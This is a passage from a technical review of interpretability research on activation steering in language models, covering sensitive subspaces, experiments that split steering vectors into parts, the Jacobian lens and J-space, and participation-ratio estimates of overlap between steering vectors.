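They also found a flaw in the 2024 plateau experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel had defined a direction as another activation minus the original one, so moving along it also removed part of the original activation. Using the difference between two unrelated activations avoids this, and those directions had a smaller effect. With this correction, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in its finding that directions towards real activations are especially sensitive. The correction does not affect the finding that real activations sit on plateaus, because that experiment compared starting points.

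### Feature-specific error correction

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether damping treats some directions differently from mixtures of them. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, keeping their length constant, and measured the response near the end of the model. For each direction they recorded the angle at which the response reached half of its maximum. (For a pair of directions, they used the smaller of the two maxima.) They then repeated this for mixtures of the pair and fitted the curve

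(x₁/r₁)ᵖ + (x₂/r₂)ᵖ = 1

Here r₁ and r₂ are the step sizes that reach the threshold along each direction alone, and x₁ and x₂ are the components of a mixture that just reaches it. The linear account predicts p = 2 on average, because a quadratic formula such as vᵀGv gives an ellipse. If p is larger, reaching the threshold takes a longer step along a mixture than along either direction alone.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
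|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Differences between random activations are the most demanding control, because they inherit the covariance of real activations and lack only a shared concept. p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as the difference-in-means vectors were rotated towards random directions. p was also above 2 for difference-in-means vectors in five other models.

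The departure from the linear account is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either alone to reach the threshold, which is 6% longer for p = 2.42. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true p is higher, because difference-in-means vectors only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They acknowledge that plateaus could reflect some other kind of robustness, and that searching for a high p turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

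Differences in sensitivity between directions were much larger than this effect. The KL divergence for the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times that for the least responsive one. This is good evidence that the model is not equally sensitive to all directions, at least for large rotations at an early layer.

### How the effect grows with strength

The competing explanations predict different effects as v⊥ gets longer. If v⊥ lies in the null space of J in every context, the logits change only through normalisation and other nonlinearities. If a small part of v⊥ lies in a sensitive subspace, the logits change in proportion to the length of v⊥ from the start, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that length. If later layers damp v⊥, the effect stays small up to some threshold and then grows much faster than linearly.

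All of these explanations predict that a short enough random vector will barely change trait scores, so the trait tests cannot distinguish between them. The logit test at matched length rules out the null-space explanation for the directions it used, but it used only one length, so it cannot distinguish dilution from damping. Measuring the logits at several lengths, from 1 to well beyond the length of v, would distinguish the two.

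In Shafran and Geva's check on random directions, the quadratic formula held even for long steps, which favours dilution. However, the clearest plateaus come from experiments that change one of the first layers and measure near the end of the model, and Shafran and Geva's shallowest layer was a fifth of the way through. Averaging can also hide thresholds. In the experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues, the distance at which the output changed fastest had a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of about 5, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than any single curve. Dilution and damping may both be real, and damping may matter more for changes to early layers.

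### Changing the length of the activation

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of the activation. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) changed the two separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At a layer three quarters of the way through each model, they rotated each activation until it had a chosen cosine with a difference-in-means vector for truthfulness, sentiment or low toxicity. They then scaled its length by 0.9 to 1.2.

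The table shows perplexity relative to the unsteered model and, in brackets, the improvement on the target trait in percentage points.

| Cosine with steering vector | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 (2.0) | 1.10 (1.6) | 1.12 (0.8) |
| 0.3 | 1.76 (6.5) | 1.71 (6.0) | 1.69 (6.0) |
| 0.5 | 9.8 (6.7) | 8.0 (6.7) | 6.2 (7.3) |
| 0.7 | 263 (2.3) | 152 (3.5) | 84 (4.8) |

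The activation's length had little effect on the trait, at most 2.5 percentage points at any one angle. At a cosine of 0.7, this difference about doubled the gain, from 2.3 to 4.8 points, but the model's predictions had deteriorated badly by then at every length. Under strong steering, length had a large effect on perplexity, which rose when the activation was shorter and fell when it was longer. At a cosine of 0.3, where steering was still fairly mild, length hardly affected either measure.

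Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information unrelated to the steered concept. But scaling an activation does not change the proportions within it, and the next layer normalises its input anyway. A longer activation does make later layers' additions smaller relative to the existing stream, which may limit how far those layers amplify the disturbance, though the experiment does not test this.

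They also rotated the rest of the activation while keeping the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed. A rotation of 0.1 radians (about 6°) in either direction raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and a rotation of 0.2 radians raised it by 22% to 23%. Doubling the angle roughly quadrupled the increase, as the quadratic formula predicts, with no sign of a flat region. However, these activations had already been steered, which may have moved them off their plateaus.

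Principal components did more damage than isotropic random directions in this test. At 0.2 radians, they raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, while random directions raised it by 15% to 21%. Each figure averages only two combinations of model and dataset, but Lee and Heimersheim found the same order in the middle of GPT-2. Quemy found the opposite in GPT-2's final residual stream. Whether high-variance directions affect the output more or less than random ones therefore seems to depend on the model and layer.

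## Experiments that split a steering vector into two parts

Splitting a steering vector v in two and steering with each part separately can show which part produces its effect, which adding random directions to v does not. The experimenter chooses a subspace S, then adds the projection of v onto S, Pv, in one run and the residual, v − Pv, in another. If the effective-subspace thesis is right, the projection onto some small S should produce nearly all of v's effect, even though most of v lies in the residual.

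The energy fraction ε is the natural benchmark for the share of the effect that the projection keeps. Suppose the effect is linear, so that any vector v has the effect g·v for some fixed gradient g, and the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. The gradient g is a multiple of v plus a remainder perpendicular to v. If the remainder is unrelated to S, it adds nothing to the projection's effect on average, so the projection keeps a share ε of the whole effect. A share much larger than ε suggests that the measured output is especially sensitive to the part of v in S. For example, the vector (1, 3) has 10% of its energy along the first axis. If the effect is six times the first coordinate plus the second, the whole vector has an effect of 9 and its projection onto the first axis has an effect of 6, or 67% of the whole.

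The two parts usually differ in length, so experimenters also rescale each to the length of v. This shows whether a part has little effect only because it is short. Shafran and Geva ran a related test with causal probes, but they trained new vectors inside a subspace instead of splitting existing ones.

### A few directions that carry the choice of letter

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, applied this design to multiple-choice questions about social norms, which ask whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They computed difference-in-means vectors from pairs of these questions, using the activation just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

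When they built the vectors, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" might therefore just move it from A to C. To test this, they kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters in the five other possible ways. If A now means "expected", the vector should favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C if it encodes the letter.

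To build the subspace for each model, they computed the gradient of the difference between each pair of letter logits with respect to the activation, scaled the gradients to unit length and found their leading directions. They considered 2, 4, 8 or 16 directions and chose the smallest number that captured 90% of the gradients' energy on new prompts. This gave 4 directions for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen.

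The table shows averages over the four models and five reassignments. The letter effect is the change in the probability gap between the target's original letter and the source's. The meaning effect is the same change, measured between the letters that now carry the target and source labels. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence), which measures how much the probabilities of the three answers changed in any direction.

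| Vector added | Energy fraction | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Projection | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 | 0.103 |
| Residual | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Projection, rescaled to full length | – | 0.390 | 0.015 | 0.244 |
| Residual, rescaled to full length | – | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Random, inside the subspace | – | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
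| Random, outside the subspace | – | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The projection kept 96.3% of the letter effect with 15.4% of the vector's energy, while the residual kept 1.0% of the effect with the other 84.6%. In each of the four models, the projection kept between 93% and 104% of the effect. The separation was less sharp with only two directions, where the projection kept about 73% of the effect and the residual about 20%.

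Rescaling did not make the residual effective, as it was already only 8% shorter than the whole vector. Rescaling made the projection about 2.5 times longer and raised its letter effect to 1.8 times that of the original vector. The effect grew less than the length did, probably because probabilities level off as they approach 0 or 1. A vector computed directly as the average gradient had a slightly larger effect, although its cosine with the original vector was only 0.329. Its cosine with the projection was 0.845.

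The random vectors inside the subspace were covariance-matched and as long as the projection, but on average had only 4% of its letter effect. The letter effect therefore also depends on a vector's direction within the subspace. But the low average is partly a result of the design, because a random vector is as likely to favour A as C, so the letter effects would largely cancel even if each one were strong. The overall shift cannot cancel in this way, and by that measure the random vectors almost matched the projection. In Shafran and Geva's terms, they had the capacity but not the alignment. They also shifted the answers about 50 times as much as random vectors outside the subspace did, despite being less than half as long.

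An energy fraction of 15.4% is high for so few directions, since an isotropic random vector would have 0.1% to 0.4% of its energy there. It is probably high because the activation just before the answer already encodes which letter the model is about to write. When Gao and colleagues instead computed vectors from the end of the situation's description, before the question and options, the letter effect fell by 98%.

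### A subspace chosen for the effect it explains

The effect that the projection preserved was mostly a pull towards a letter rather than the intended judgement. For the whole vector, the letter effect was twelve times the meaning effect. However, the meaning effect is an average over reassignments, and a vector that always favours C will push towards the intended label under some reassignments and away from it under others. In Qwen, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect. It was also larger under all five reassignments on a second dataset, which asks whether actions are bad, ok or good.

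The residual's near-zero effect on the letters largely follows from the choice of subspace. The subspace holds about 93% of the energy of the letter logits' gradients, so to first order a vector outside it can hardly change those logits. The remaining 7% or nonlinear effects could still have mattered. At the strength used for steering, first-order predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the observed changes. The experiment does establish that the same few directions work across many prompts and that most of the vector's energy lies outside them.

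The residual's apparent inactivity depends on the output. In a further test, Gao and colleagues kept the subspace computed from A, B and C but labelled the options X, Y and Z, or 1, 2 and 3. The projection still kept 95% of the effect for X, Y and Z and 83% for the numbers. But the total effect fell to about half with the new letters and about an eighth with the numbers, while the residual's share rose from 1.5% to 4% with the new letters and 19% with the numbers. The residual also kept about a third of the small meaning effect in the table.

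None of this establishes which part of a vector controls free text. Gao and colleagues tested open-ended generation, but they used different, previously published vectors and did not split them. These vectors targeted hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama-2 chat models. Three language models rated the responses from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings.

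| Behaviour | Multiple-choice effect | Open-ended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | 3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 |

The first column is the change in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, averaged over the two models. The hallucination and refusal vectors had the same multiple-choice effect, but only the hallucination vector changed what the models wrote. The sycophancy vector made the models more sycophantic in free text without raising the multiple-choice score. A projection that keeps 96% of a vector's multiple-choice effect could therefore keep much more or much less of its effect on free text.

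### A subspace shared across tasks

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates its answer one token at a time. Researchers usually compute steering vectors from activations on prompts. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, looked instead for directions that many tasks use during generation. Their procedure for one layer is:

1. Run the model on 128 prompts from each task and record its activations as it generates tokens.
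2. Subtract each task's average, pool the activations, apply PCA and keep enough directions to hold 95% of the variance.
3. Among these, select the directions that hold at least 0.1% of the retained variance in every task. (A looser version requires only most tasks.)

At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with eight tasks, the second step kept 2,989 of the 4,096 directions and the third kept 109. The procedure never measures how the output responds, so this shared subspace is defined by high variance rather than by its effect on the output. The subspace also depends on which tasks are used. With 13 tasks, no direction in the same model passed the threshold in all of them, and 35 passed it in at least eight.

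To test whether the model needs these directions, Shao and colleagues deleted the activation's component in the shared subspace during generation. They compared this with deleting the component in a subspace of the same size that was either random or derived from prompts by the same method. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their results for each task.

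| Type of answer | Directions deleted | From generation | From prompts | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 7 tasks | 48 | −19.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Multiple choice, 8 tasks | 126 | −19.0 | −18.2 | +0.1 |
| Multiple choice, 8 tasks | 16 | −12.6 | −12.1 | 0.0 |
| Written out, 8 tasks | 129 | −18.0 | −4.3 | +0.4 |

Deleting the shared subspace did far more damage than deleting random directions. Shao and colleagues also conclude that a subspace derived from prompts is a poor substitute, but their multiple-choice results are mixed. The first row supports this conclusion, whereas in the second and third rows deleting the prompt-derived subspace did almost as much damage as deleting the shared one. The evidence for a difference is stronger when the model writes out its answer. On grade-school arithmetic problems, for example, deleting 126 directions found during generation reduced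 accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while deleting the prompt-derived ones left it at 19.1%.

A random subspace is a weak control for a high-variance one because it holds much less of the activation. Shao and colleagues therefore also deleted 1,843 directions from outside the shared subspace, which together held about as much energy as the shared ones. Accuracy on a test of common-sense knowledge rose from 51.7% to 54.0%, but it fell to 21.7% when they deleted the shared subspace instead, so the amount of energy removed does not explain the damage.

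Deleting the shared subspace reduced accuracy by 11.7 points when the options were scored by letter. It still reduced accuracy by 7.8 points when they were scored by their full text, so the damage was not limited to choosing a letter.

### Nearly the same energy fraction, the opposite result

Shao and colleagues then removed the shared subspace from steering vectors instead of from the activations. For three tasks, they report that 39% to 41% of each vector's length lay in the subspace. Squaring these percentages gives energy fractions of 15% to 16%, close to the 15.4% in the experiment with letters. The effects below are average changes in the margin between two possible answers.

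| Task | Energy in shared subspace | Effect of whole vector | Effect of residual | Effect kept by residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 16.4% | 0.038 | 0.031 | 81% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 14.9% | 0.017 | 0.016 | 94% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 15.3% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 156% |

The residual kept most of the steering effect, and for sentiment it worked better than the whole vector. In the first two tasks, it kept roughly the share of the effect that its energy would predict. The effects are small, and Shao and colleagues did not steer with the projection alone, but there is no sign that the shared subspace produced most of the effect.

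The difference between the two studies probably comes from how they chose the subspace. Gao and colleagues chose it using gradients of the output they later measured, while Shao and colleagues chose it using variance. A model can depend on a high-variance subspace even if some steering vectors don't work through it. Deleting the subspace from the activations removes information that later layers use, but deleting it from a steering vector only stops the experimenter from adding to that information.

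Shao and colleagues tested one open-ended case, a vector that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat talk like a pirate. They removed the parts of the vector that lie along the leading principal components of the activations during generation. In sampled text, the whole vector produced at least two pirate words 3.3% of the time. Removing 16 components, which held 22% of the vector's energy, raised this to 10.0%, and removing 128, which held 30%, gave 6.3%. When the model always chose its most likely token, the rates were 4%, 12% and 0%. It is hard to say how much the removed parts mattered because success was so rare.

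### What a residual can still do

Other studies have removed a single direction from a steering vector, with very different results. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that a speech model's steering vectors for several emotions shared a large component. In one layer, at least 79% of the anger vector's energy lay along that shared direction. Removing it and rescaling the rest left a vector that produced less anger than no steering. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), removing a direction associated with the moment when the model begins its answer reduced steering success by 26% to 36% in three language models. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied vectors that induce a second, unintended behaviour. Removing the second behaviour's own difference-in-means direction did not stop the vector from inducing it.

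One can also split a vector by coordinates, keeping some of its d numbers and setting the rest to zero. For refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) kept the coordinates that contributed most to the behaviour and found that 4% to 15% of them were enough to preserve most of the effect in three models. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that the effect fell sharply once the coordinates kept held less than about half of the vector's energy. A vector can thus depend on few coordinates because they hold most of its energy, so counting the directions kept does not replace measuring the fraction of energy kept.

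Even when a steering vector's projection onto a subspace carries nearly all of its effect, vectors outside that subspace may produce the same effect, and splitting the original vector cannot reveal them. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* trained a series of steering vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a science benchmark, the first vector on its own gave an accuracy of 67.5%, and the eighth still gave 62.0%.

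The part of a steering vector that does not contribute to the intended behaviour may still have side effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) split steering vectors into a part along a direction specific to each test example and a part perpendicular to that direction. Outputs were most stable when the perpendicular part was reduced the most.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives a clearer example. They added steering vectors to the attention queries, which determine how much the model attends to each earlier token, and removed the components that drew attention away from the few tokens the model relied on most. The remaining vector kept over 95% of the steering effect but did only a fifth to a seventh as much damage to reasoning and other unrelated abilities as the full vector. If they had measured only the intended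 behaviour, the removed part would have looked almost inert, although it caused most of the damage.

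## Whether the effective subspace changes with context

Shafran and Geva's median counts of 23 to 47 sensitive directions are for one context at a time. If the same few dozen directions matter for every prompt, one small subspace is enough to explain steering. If each prompt has its own sensitive directions, a direction that has no effect in one prompt may have a strong effect in another, and few directions have little effect in every prompt.

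Suppose that in each of 100 contexts the output responds equally to 30 directions and not at all to any others, and that all 3,000 directions are perpendicular to one another. Together they span 73% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. A steering vector that lies inside one context's subspace has no effect in the other 99. A vector spread evenly over all 3,000 directions has 1% of its energy in each context's subspace, so it has a tenth of the largest possible capacity in every context.

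Now suppose that 20 of the 30 directions are the same in every context and only 10 are new. There are 1,020 directions in total, but the shared 20 account for two thirds of the sensitivity in every context. The average of G over the 100 contexts then has a PR of 45, compared with 3,000 when the contexts share no directions. The average can therefore have a low PR even when a thousand other directions each matter in some context.

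### The best direction for a concept

Shafran and Geva tested whether the same direction promotes a concept in different contexts. They took eight neutral contexts for each of their 50 concepts and computed, separately in each context, the direction whose effect on the logits correlates best with the concept's list of tokens:

v* ∝ (G + μI)⁻¹JᵀFr

Here JᵀFr is the gradient of the concept's probability. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix turns it away from directions that also change unrelated tokens, and the constant μ limits the weight on directions with very little effect.

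In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most of the four models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Shafran and Geva then tested each direction in another context and compared its alignment there with that of the context's own best direction. The transferred direction had, on average, less than 10% of the best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

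These results are good evidence that no single direction is best for a concept everywhere, but they don't show that the sensitive subspace changes. The best directions could differ between contexts and still lie in the same subspace, since two directions drawn at random from a 30-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of about 0.18 in magnitude. Alignment is also a correlation, so it ignores the size of the output change. A transferred direction could keep its full capacity to change the output but promote the wrong tokens. The formula probably exaggerates the differences too, because the inverse matrix gives extra weight to directions with little effect.

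The causal probes, which use only the 128 leading eigenvectors of an averaged G, suggest that contexts share part of the subspace. If contexts shared nothing, as in the example with 3,000 directions, a vector confined to those eigenvectors would have only about 1.2 times the average capacity of a random vector in Llama. But confining the vectors in this way improved steering in all four models. This inference is weaker because the training texts for one concept may have more in common than arbitrary prompts do, and because there was no control with a random subspace.

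### Which dimensions a text uses

*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024), an earlier and much rougher study posted on the forum LessWrong, looked at whole subspaces. It collected the activations from every layer and token of a text and used singular value decomposition to find their leading directions. It then projected everything the layers wrote to the residual stream onto the top n directions, and looked for the n at which the model gave the text the same probability as before. For a short text about the meaning of life, n was 1,886 out of 4,096.

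Across four texts, any two subspaces overlapped almost exactly as much as expected by chance. For example, if one text used 60% of the dimensions and another used 70%, they would share about 42% by chance. tailcalled then repeated the analysis on 1,291 texts the model had generated without a prompt, most of them maths exercises. Every direction was used in at least about half the texts, so none seemed to belong to one topic.

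The larger sample is evidence against random subspaces. With 1,291 random subspaces, the share of texts using each direction would stay within about 3 percentage points of the average. In tailcalled's data, the share ranged from about half to nearly all, so some directions were used much more widely than others. Comparing pairs of texts could easily miss this. If usage varied between directions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average overlap would exceed the chance value by only 0.01, which is roughly the error in the comparison.

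The method has more basic problems because it ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the output, and pools layers that may use the same direction differently. The text about the meaning of life has roughly 70 tokens, so its activations from 32 layers can span at most about 2,300 directions. The count of 1,886 therefore partly reflects the text's length. tailcalled described the work as a null result from a few days of experiments and listed several arbitrary choices, including the division of directions into used and unused.

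### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Shao and colleagues' subspace shared across tasks was also chosen by variance. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead looked for directions with a consistent effect on the output. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the residual stream h changes the stream at the end of the model, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

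K = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying K by the unembedding matrix W_U gives W_U K, which has one row per vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the direction that, averaged over contexts, most increases the score of "spider" now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with the word's particular role in that prompt.

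There are more of these lens vectors than dimensions, and in the middle layers they span most of the residual stream. But only about 25 are noticeably active at a typical position. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Each choice of 25 vectors gives a different cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones rather than a linear subspace. Different lens vectors are active in different contexts, as in the example with 3,000 directions, but each vector is associated with the same word in every context.

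The active lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation variance than the same number of random directions. Yet in the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as isotropic random directions.

### Swapping and removing the contents of the J-space

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

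The same swap also works in different contexts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap.

Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens, and split each into a part in the J-space and a remainder. They rescaled the parts to the same length before swapping them.

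| Task | Energy in J-space | Success with J-space part | Success with remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Questions with an unspoken intermediate step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Success meant that the new item reached the top five predictions in the naming task, or that the new answer came first in the other task. Rescaling stretched the J-space part about fourfold in the naming task but hardly changed the remainder, so the remainder's weak effect is the more informative result. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space components at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to zero in the naming task and 6% in the other. Later layers had apparently been copying the concept back into the J-space.

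They then removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, which covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were essentially unaffected. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a control in three other models, where removing ten lens vectors for random words left 87% to 97% of answers intact. Losing an arbitrary ten dimensions is therefore not enough to cause the damage.

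One experiment tested whether a direction can matter in one task and not in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage with a question, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although the vector for "Spanish" had been about as active as in the first task. Results were similar for eight passages. However, the swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could still have copied the language from there.

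### Objections to the lens

A lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model say a word, so its influence on what the model says is partly built in. The questions with an unspoken step are better evidence because the swapped word appears in neither the question nor the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, considers whether swapping "France" might work only because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". The review finds this unlikely because swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. But in its own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The review accepts the central result but expects the averaged vectors to be noisy, which is a bigger problem for interventions than for reading activations.

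The lens finds almost nothing coherent in the first third of the layers, and this may be a fault of the method. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changed how gradients pass through normalisation and feed-forward layers, so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the output. When a question asked about sushi's country of origin, the new version picked out "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original. Removing the new version's vectors also reduced accuracy more than removing the original's in nearly all the models tested. Shafran and Geva used ordinary gradients, so the low transfer they found in early layers might have a similar cause.

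*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the logit lens predicted the next token better than the J-lens at every layer of GPT-2 small. This is a weak objection to the J-lens, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same in Claude and did not design the J-lens to predict the next token.

### What averaging keeps and loses

Averaging J and averaging G answer different questions. Suppose a step along v raises the lead of one answer over another by 3 in 60% of contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other 40%. Averaging J gives an effect of +1, because the opposite effects partly cancel. G contains squares, which cannot cancel. The mean square is 7, so the typical size of the effect is about 2.6. If we leave out the weighting by token probabilities, the general relation is

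average of JᵀJ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + average of (J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄)

where J̄ is the average of J. The first term on the right is the consistent effect, and the second is the part that varies between contexts.

An averaged G therefore keeps every direction that has a large effect in enough contexts, but loses which contexts those are and whether the effect helps or harms the concept. It also gives the most weight to the most sensitive contexts, since one with ten times the usual capacity counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. An averaged J keeps the sign, but it can miss a direction that has a strong effect in every context if those effects cancel across contexts.

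Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, quantify this loss with context coherence, which is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. In the example it is 1/2.6, or 0.38. They prove that the directions favoured by an averaged Jacobian can hold almost any share of the activations' variance, so the J-space's 10% share isn't evidence of how important it is. They also show that in four open models the singular values of the average Jacobian are quite unlike those of individual Jacobians. An average with few strong directions therefore doesn't imply that individual contexts have equally few. They tested their predictions about which directions survive averaging only on small artificial tasks.

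Averaging over token positions causes a similar loss. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the sensitivity the lens is based on is uneven across positions, so including all of them adds noise from the unimportant ones. Even so, ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough for the lens to outperform two earlier methods at finding unspoken concepts in Claude. Ten prompts contain over a thousand positions, but the lens's success with so few prompts still suggests that Jacobians from different contexts have a lot in common.

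### Why a fixed steering vector fails on some prompts

To first order, a steering vector v changes a score in context c by g_c·v, where g_c is the gradient of the score. The average effect depends only on the average gradient, which can be useful even when individual gradients differ widely. If the gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, their average over many contexts has a typical cosine of √0.2, or 0.45, with each of them. A vector taken from a single context would have a cosine of only 0.2 with the others. (Difference-in-means vectors average activations instead of gradients, so these figures don't apply to them directly.)

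A vector with a positive average effect can still fail in many contexts. In the example above, v helps by 1 on average but backfires in 40% of contexts. Braun found similar failure rates in practice. All seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with a positive average effect on the logits, but 29% to 43% of test examples moved in the wrong direction. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. If the effects were normally distributed, failure rates of 29% to 43% would imply a standard deviation of roughly two to six times the average effect.

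Stronger steering does not reliably help on prompts where a vector fails. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at standard strengths. A strength of 8 moved the logits on almost all prompts, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. A longer step can compensate when the vector has low capacity on a prompt, but it pushes the output further in the wrong direction when g_c·v is negative, at least while the linear approximation holds.

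## Computing overlap between steering vectors in the effective subspace

The cosine between two steering vectors is hard to interpret without knowing how large a cosine to expect by chance. The cosine of two isotropic random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream but 0.15 in a subspace of 47 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which derives this distribution for text embeddings, treats a cosine as significant if it exceeds three standard deviations. That puts the cut-off at 0.047 in the full stream and 0.44 in the subspace, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above the cut-off in the full stream but not significant in the subspace.

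### Chance overlap and the participation ratio

Real steering vectors spread unevenly over the d dimensions, and the subspace they fill has no clear edge, so it isn't obvious which n to use. The right choice is the participation ratio (PR).

Let u and v be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For a fixed u, the average of (u·v)² over v is uᵀΣu. Averaging that over u gives tr(Σ²), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The average squared length of u is tr(Σ). Therefore

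E[(u·v)²] / (E‖u‖²)² = tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)² = Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1/PR

If every vector has length 1, the left side is exactly the average squared cosine. If the lengths vary, it is an approximation. Either way, a typical cosine is about 1/√PR, and the number of coordinates d drops out. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) writes the PR in the same form, as a ratio of average similarities. One can therefore calculate a PR from a list of pairwise cosines without computing any eigenvalues. (If the vectors' mean isn't zero, the formula holds with the average of uuᵀ in place of the covariance.)

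*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which investigates how models detect that someone has injected a steering vector, gives the necessary numbers for 500 concepts such as bread and justice. For each concept, the researchers recorded the activation of Gemma3-27B on "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average over 100 unrelated words. The vectors have 5,376 dimensions. Their pairwise cosines had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281, whereas isotropic vectors of that width would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The average squared cosine is

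0.032² + 0.281² ≈ 0.080

and its reciprocal is 12.5. The vectors overlap as if they had about 12 dimensions. The largest principal component held 18.4% of their variance, which on its own limits the PR to about 30.

Some of the overlap comes from related concepts, since the 500 words fall into about 20 categories. If the categories were equally large, about 5% of pairs would share a category. Even if all those pairs had a cosine of 0.8, the remaining pairs would still overlap about as much as random vectors in 20 dimensions. So a cosine of 0.3 between two of these vectors doesn't show that their concepts are related, although it is more than 20 times what would be expected for random vectors in the full width.

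The 12 dimensions describe how the concept vectors vary, not how many directions the output responds to.

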